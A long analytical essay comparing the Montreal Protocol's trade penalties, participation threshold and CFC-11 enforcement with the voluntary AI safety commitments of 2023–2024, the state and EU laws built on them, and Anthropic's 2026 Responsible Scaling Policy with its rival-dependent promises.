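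*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, argues that developing countries could have bargained for more and that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable. The second criticism has some merit, since a country could spend those ten years building an industry that it would then have to close. But nearly all developing countries eventually complied.

### DuPont and the substitutes

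DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted regulation for years. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming people's health by damaging the ozone layer. In early March 1988, when three American senators asked it to keep the promise, the company replied that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

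DuPont's promise had let it decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough. By the time it acted, the treaty had also changed its commercial position. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they were hard to sell while rivals could offer the cheaper gas. A limit on everyone created a market for the substitutes, and Barrett points out that the companies already making CFCs were the best placed to supply it. DuPont had backed international limits since 1986, a year before the treaty. That doesn't prove that profit was its main motive, but the treaty at least made giving up CFCs much less expensive for the company.

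The treaty also kept companies looking for better chemicals. A panel that included industry experts regularly told members which uses had workable alternatives, and members tightened the limits accordingly. Barrett argues that a company that developed a substitute could therefore expect members to restrict the chemical it replaced, which would create customers for the substitute.

### How a trade penalty changes the game

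*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a payoff example that shows how the trade ban and the entry threshold work together. Each of five countries either keeps 5 for itself or contributes it to a global public good. Each contribution gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit of 2. A country also gains 3 for each partner it trades freely with.

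Suppose first that all five trade freely whatever they do about the public good. Then suppose that contributors put tariffs on non-contributors, who retaliate, so that each group trades freely only within itself. One country's payoffs are:

| Other countries that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade always free: contribute | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Trade always free: stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
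| Trade penalty: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade penalty: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

When trade is always free, a country gets 3 more by staying out in every column, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With the penalty, a country does better by contributing once three others do, getting 17 instead of 14, which makes this an assurance game. If all five contribute, each gets 22 and nobody pays a tariff.

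In general, contributing pays when the number of other contributors is more than

(N − 1)/2 + f/(2t)

where N is the number of countries, f is the gain from free riding (here 5 − 2 = 3) and t is the value of free trade with one partner. The result here is 2.5. If trade with each partner is worth 1 instead of 3, the result is 3.5, and a country will contribute only if all four others do. If trade is worth less than 0.75 per partner, the penalty is too weak and the prisoner's dilemma remains.

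The trade penalty cuts the payoff of a country that pledges alone from 17 to 2, because it has started a trade war with everyone else. Minimum participation removes that danger. If the agreement binds nobody until three countries have signed, a country that signs early loses nothing while it waits. Once three have signed, the other two gain by signing too.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, in groups of five. In some groups, any one player could impose the trade penalty on everyone, and each player then chose freely whether to contribute. In others, the penalty applied only if the number of players voting for it reached a threshold, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. When trade was worth 3 per partner, 19 of the 20 groups under each arrangement tried the penalty. Of those without a threshold, 15 coordinated very well and four failed, while nearly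 all of those with a threshold succeeded. When trade was worth only 1, all 20 groups without a threshold tried the penalty, but fewer than half succeeded. Three quarters of the groups with a threshold tried it, and these groups succeeded.

The threshold made groups slower to try the penalty but much less likely to fail once they had. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Protocol's own entry rule this way, as a minimum chosen with the tipping point in mind. Real negotiators had no payoff table, and their threshold of two thirds of consumption was at best an informed guess.

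### Whether the threat did the work

A threat works only if others believe it. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's trade threat was believable because members would have wanted to carry it out. By refusing to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, they would stop production from moving there and protect their own companies.

He contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Its members agreed that a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could avoid the penalty by asking for a limit generous enough to absorb it or by refusing to take part.

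No member ever had to impose the ozone trade ban. That could be because the threat worked or because no country needed threatening, and the lack of sanctions alone cannot show which. The best evidence is Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), which uses the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate whether one ratification encouraged others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, it did, because of the trade restriction. The estimate depends on how well the model separates this influence from everything else that was making the treaty more attractive at the time, such as better substitutes and worse news about the ozone hole.

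Ozone was also arguably an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that substitutes were available, the risk of skin cancer was easy to explain, and the expected benefits were high enough to justify some influential states in acting alone. Those states were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". But the United States had acted alone only on spray cans, the cheapest use to give up, and smaller countries could still have gained from letting others do the work, so the penalties probably mattered most for them.

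### Catching the CFC-11 violation

By 2010 every member of the treaty was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for ordinary uses. The amount in the atmosphere had been falling steadily, but in May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. This implied that the world was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before. Old insulation still leaks CFC-11, but they thought demolishing buildings was unlikely to explain so large a rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

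Stations on remote islands and mountaintops can show that world emissions have risen, but not exactly where. To locate the source, scientists need stations close enough to catch plumes of polluted air before they disperse. Two such stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, had recorded spikes of CFC-11 that grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia had recorded no such increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

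In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues combined the measurements with weather data to trace the plumes to their sources. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This increase accounted for 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise.

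The air measurements could not show which factories were responsible. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) then found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the violation began. The global decline also became steeper again.

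Scientists took about five years to announce that something was wrong, and six to publish where much of the gas was coming from. Emissions fell within about a year of the alarm becoming public. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, though no one can be sure how much. The factories were also breaking Chinese law, so the government could enforce the treaty without admitting to a secret programme of its own. This made the case a much easier test than the Soviet weapons programme would have been.

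Scientists were also lucky that the network had stations within range of the factories. Most of Africa, South America and the rest of Asia lay outside the range of any station that could locate a source. If the factories had been there, scientists would have known that somebody was cheating but not who. They never traced the rest of the rise with the same confidence. In The Conversation (2019), the researchers called for more stations so that they could identify violations sooner.

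Those gaps still worry the treaty's members. The mismatch between what monitoring stations measure and what countries report was one of the more contentious subjects at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental talks. By July 2026, governments had put better atmospheric monitoring and the fund's 2027–2029 budget on the agenda for their next annual meeting.

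The ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the September bulletin of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), though one mild year may owe much to the weather. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica if countries kept to current policies (dates from Carbon News). But the WMO warns that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

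### When a single violator is enough

The 7,000 tonnes from eastern China were less than 2% of the CFC-11 sold in 1987. Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so six years of cheating on that scale could undo only a small part of the treaty's benefit. With a germ laboratory or an AI company, a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

When each actor runs its own risk, a treaty can still be well worth having even if one actor stays out. If five laboratories each run a 10% yearly risk of causing the harm, the total risk is 41% a year. It falls to 10% if four of them join and bring their own risk to zero. If the fifth runs a 50% risk instead, the total falls only from 67% to 50%.

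Of the ozone treaty's provisions, the grace period would work least well for harms that any single actor can cause. Letting poorer countries produce CFCs for ten more years added a limited amount of gas. But a laboratory with a ten-year exemption and a 10% risk of causing a disaster each year would have a 65% chance of causing one before the exemption ended.

Montreal-style measurement also fails, even if it becomes faster, because it detects the harm itself, when it is too late to prevent it. Members would need to detect preparations such as construction, purchases or tests, which ozone scientists never had to do.

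A minimum participation rule can still get countries to join, but reaching the minimum does not make anyone safe when any single actor can cause the harm. Two thirds of the world's CFC users could provide two thirds of the possible protection, while two thirds of the world's weapons laboratories might provide very little. The threshold therefore helps only if the trade penalty then brings in all the rest.

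The trade penalty also still has some effect, but only on actors who value the trade. A government that wants a secret weapon badly enough will accept the loss. Besides punishing outsiders, the Protocol's ban stopped members from selling them CFCs, which a country without its own factory needed to do any damage. Where one violator is enough to cause the harm, denying the means may be worth more than the punishment, because it works even on an actor who doesn't care about being punished, though it doesn't stop a country that can make what it needs.

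The fund becomes more useful because it can pay for the least careful actor's safety measures. But donors have to choose carefully what to pay for. Under Kyoto, companies could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. By one estimate that Barrett cites, they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. The ozone fund avoided this by paying the cost of switching to other chemicals. A fund that paid laboratories according to how dangerous they were would likewise give them a reason to become more dangerous.

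A cheap substitute helps under every rule because it makes acting safely less expensive, which reduces the need for pledges and penalties. But Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 years after most of the industry had switched, reportedly because it cost less than the legal alternatives. The ozone layer could withstand the emissions from a few such factories. If a single violator is enough to cause the harm, however, the substitute has to be attractive even to the actor who cares least about safety.

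## The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 and what companies did afterwards

In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI companies made two sets of safety promises. The White House obtained the first, and the governments of Britain and South Korea obtained the second. Neither set carried a penalty for breaking it, and neither had anything like the ozone treaty's trade ban or the atmospheric measurements scientists could use to check compliance with that treaty.

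### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other five promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what each model can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

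The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched the leading ones. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The companies intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did.

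In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House text. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House promises and adds a more demanding one. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a policy stating which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. It had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

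Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. No company's duties depended on whether the others kept their word, so the commitments were in effect 16 unilateral pledges made on the same day. Four more companies had signed by the time of the Paris summit.

### Whether one company's example moved the others

Anthropic had published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The others followed in this order:

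| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024, days before Seoul | Google DeepMind |
| Around the Paris summit, February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| Also by March 2025 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The last row comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents.

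The dates in the table can't alone show whether Anthropic's example or the British government's request mattered more when OpenAI published its framework. Anthropic's two closest rivals published similar documents within eight months of Anthropic's, before the Seoul text asked them to, which looks like imitation. Britain's technology secretary had also asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published. Six companies responded on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling", under which a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it slow down or pause. OpenAI published its framework after all of this.

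The companies also had advisers in common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky writes in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that he helped develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky also helped design Anthropic's policy. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. If the same few people were recommending the same policy to several companies, those companies would have produced similar documents even without caring what their rivals did.

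Companies also had a reason to sign in Seoul because they expected regulation. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and that August California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety protocols and yearly outside audits, though the governor vetoed it. A company that already had a framework could hope that lawmakers would copy it instead of writing something stricter. This may explain why companies were willing to sign, but it doesn't explain why so many published their frameworks in the same two weeks.

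Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their policies just before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. The summit deadline explains this timing much better than Anthropic's example does. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes the flurry of announcements from Paris.

Anthropic's example probably influenced other companies mostly through governments. It gave officials something specific to ask for and evidence that a leading company could accept it, and the officials then set a deadline. This influence is real, but it differs from the kind in an assurance game, where rivals take more care because a pledge has reassured them. This evidence does not show that Anthropic's rivals trusted it more, or that they slowed down because it had promised to.

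A company can copy another's safety framework much more easily than the restraint it describes. METR compared the 12 published frameworks in December 2025. All 12 described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. Seven committed the company to testing for a model's full abilities, without which it may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework didn't specify which safeguards each level of danger required, leaving the company to decide case by case.

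### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the full team settled the rest.

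The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The weakest-link problem is most obvious with theft, since a thief who wants a powerful model can pick the least protected of several similar ones. But a zero does not necessarily mean bad security, because some of the 11 barely develop models of their own, and Meta gave away the weights of its main models.

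The scores measure what companies disclosed, although only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score badly if it disclosed little about it. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and pictures was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

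The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to, since this information helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

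Four developers made a similar promise at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, agreeing to let the British institute test models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The simplest test of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a safety framework. Of the 20 eventual signatories, 12 had done so by December 2025. Inflection had not, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' safety promises, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original 16 signatories had not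 met every part of the commitments.

Several of the companies without frameworks, including Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Karnofsky points out that someone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If such a model proved dangerous, its developer could not withdraw it, so these companies' decisions before release matter a great deal.

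Publishing a framework did not end the problems. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes three cases:

- xAI replaced its draft with a fuller framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%.
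- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that its framework then required safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure.
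- The same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. It first pointed to safety evaluations of the older model, then said it had also done new ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and the Google case depends partly on inference. The xAI case is the clearest because xAI had committed to a number, which outsiders can easily check, though a company can also aim to land just below it. OpenAI stood to gain from the release and also decided what its own policy meant, and no outside body could overrule it before the model went on sale.

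In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules for sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. He considers voluntary company commitments the weakest of the six, but also the one that governs the most capable systems.

### From pledges to laws

Lawmakers built directly on the voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, states that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The amended text of New York's RAISE Act repeats the passage almost word for word (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both acts require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

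In Europe, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
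|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| If a company weakens its framework | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Same as SB 53 | It must record how and why it made the change, give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days, and stay at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
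| Outside the framework duty | Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less; models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer | The same, plus models with no connection to New York and academic research at the state's universities | Companies that do not sign; models without "systemic risk" |

New York's law was originally stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

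Neither American law stops a company from weakening its framework. A company that makes a material change has to publish it and explain why, but it doesn't need an official's approval. Companies often change their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards, when the company dropped its promise to pause. Publication at least lets rivals, staff and journalists see what has changed, which the White House commitments did not require.

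The European requirement to stay at the state of the art comes closer to setting a minimum standard. It also means that if one careful company shows a strong safeguard is workable, regulators can ask why its rivals don't use it. But if the leading companies all relax their safeguards together, what counts as state of the art may fall too.

The American laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because they penalize a company for breaking its own framework. Gallagher reports that Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. That document defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The fines do little to offset this incentive, since a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, which Gallagher says Anthropic was approaching in early 2026, takes in $1 million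 in about 26 minutes.

Gaps in coverage matter more for these rules than they did for the ozone treaty. California does not require a framework from a developer with $400 million in revenue, even if its model is as powerful as its larger rivals', though the developer must still report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign the European code, saying it could harm innovation. None of the three texts exempts companies for being foreign, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or assets in the United States, even though the developer's open-weight model could still reach Californians.

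### Cheap talk or a first draft

Critics argue that this record was predictable, because companies gave up almost nothing by signing and governments could not tell which of them were sincere. Wildeford describes the resulting competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that ignores safety can move faster and take customers from those that keep their promises. His example of backtracking is Google, which promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard their scaling policies once the policies became inconvenient.

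Wildeford also makes the case for such promises. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory, and lawmakers who wait for companies to try a rule first are less likely to write one that backfires. A promise can also acquire legal force without a new statute. Courts that have to decide whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most AI developers have adopted becomes harder for the rest to skip. (By the same logic, a poor industry standard may help a careless company defend itself.)

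Companies also sometimes had to spend money to keep their promises. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the next level of safeguards. Those employees and the tests they develop are still useful if the company later changes its policy, and regulators need people with the same skills.

Influence on legislation is the best-supported benefit, since two states cited the voluntary frameworks among their reasons for acting. But the pledges may have limited the laws as well as helped them pass. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Gallagher thinks lawmakers had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed standards.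 That is a good argument for letting technical experts write the standards, but a weaker one for letting each company write its own.

Even the current American laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 includes a clause saying it does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress did so, American companies would still have to meet European rules for models they offer in Europe, but their frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States.

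## AI company promises that depend on what rivals do

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise, which the research group GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise and replaced part of it with promises that depend on what its rivals do.

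Under its old promise, Anthropic was supposed to pause even if nobody else did, with two exceptions. The 2023 text allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

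### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic wrote the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank until it knew more. It reached the third level in May 2025, when it added filters that block questions about making biological and chemical weapons, and better protection against theft. In a post about the policy's 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost.

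Anthropic expected the next safety levels to be much harder. One problem was knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. The ambiguous evidence made its case weak, and it found Washington more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

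The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause indefinitely.

Anthropic's other reason, given in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

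When one AI company pauses, its customers and staff may move to rivals and raise their risk, and whether this cancels the benefit of the pause depends on how careful the pausing company was to begin with. Suppose three companies each run their own risk of causing a catastrophe, 5% for the careful one and 20% for each of the others. The total risk is 39.2%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 36%. But if the move raises the other two companies' risk to just over 22% each, the total returns to 39.2%, and at 25% each it reaches 43.8%. If the pausing company had been as careless as the others, its pause would lower the total from 48.8% to 36%, and the others' risk would have to rise above 28% each to cancel that.

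The more careful a company is, the better its excuse for not pausing. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and a company that is wrong will keep going when it should have stopped. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for displacement it thought likely but had not seen.

### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's new policy has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a second, more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

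Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, even with a powerful state's help or the chief executive's level of access. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all its critical AI development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It could carry out all of these plans and still be unable to make the argument it recommends for every developer.

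A common rule might be cheaper as well as safer, as one detail of the industry list shows. Companies bound by credible rules would not have to defend their model weights against each other. They would still need protection against everyone outside the rules, but the cost of security would fall a little for each company as more joined.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promised a report on its risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers models above the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

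An appendix describes three cases in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. In the first two, "highly capable" means able to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Case | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Can this delay development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
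| All competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To reduce risk overall at least as much as they do | Yes, until it can match them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

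In the first case, Anthropic can use its lead to work on safety. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that slows down until its rival catches up. But the promise lapses when the lead does, even if Anthropic has not finished making its model safe and the rival has barely started on its own model's safety. A three-month lead therefore gives Anthropic roughly three months for safety work.

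The second case needs evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence that its models are safe. The chance that all four do is 41%. A competitor with excellent safeguards that can't or won't demonstrate them is treated the same as one that has no safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a case applies and will have to use its judgement.

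Neither case covers what may well be the normal situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Some companies' frameworks set no conditions for halting development. The old promise to pause would have mattered most in this situation, but in version 3.0 Anthropic promised no delay for it.

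### The changes after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it could also pause in cases the appendix did not cover and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A rival can't rely on a promise to consider pausing, but the addition makes clear that Anthropic could pause outside the three listed cases.

Another April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board, the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic narrowed its definition of AI that could help make new biological and chemical weapons.

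The changes to the research threshold matter more for the conditional promises, because the first two cases depend on that threshold. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, there were two ways to cross it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with signs that it will accelerate further.

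Doubling is a demanding threshold. If a year of normal progress makes AI development nine times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective. The July version also excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded them because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that very powerful research tools alone would not trigger the promises about competitors.

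Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the newest item on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August.

### The threshold is met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing with the American securities regulator, before its stock market debut, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner explains that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

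If Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model imminently, it meets one of the two conditions in the first case. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, which is hard to obtain when the leaders are a few months apart. The second case requires strong evidence that all of those competitors are safe. If Anthropic has neither kind of evidence, it can cross the most serious threshold in its policy without its conditional promises requiring a delay. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

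Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, which had special access to Anthropic's data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From the figures in Anthropic's private report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it in July, so the disagreement was narrow. But a promise that depends on such a fine measurement gives a company a lot of room to decide when the promise applies.

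METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it points to a difficulty for any companies that promise to be as safe as their rivals. They need to see each other's safety evidence, and some of that evidence describes how to build better AI. An outside reviewer who sees everything and publishes only a verdict is a partial solution, if the rivals trust the reviewer.

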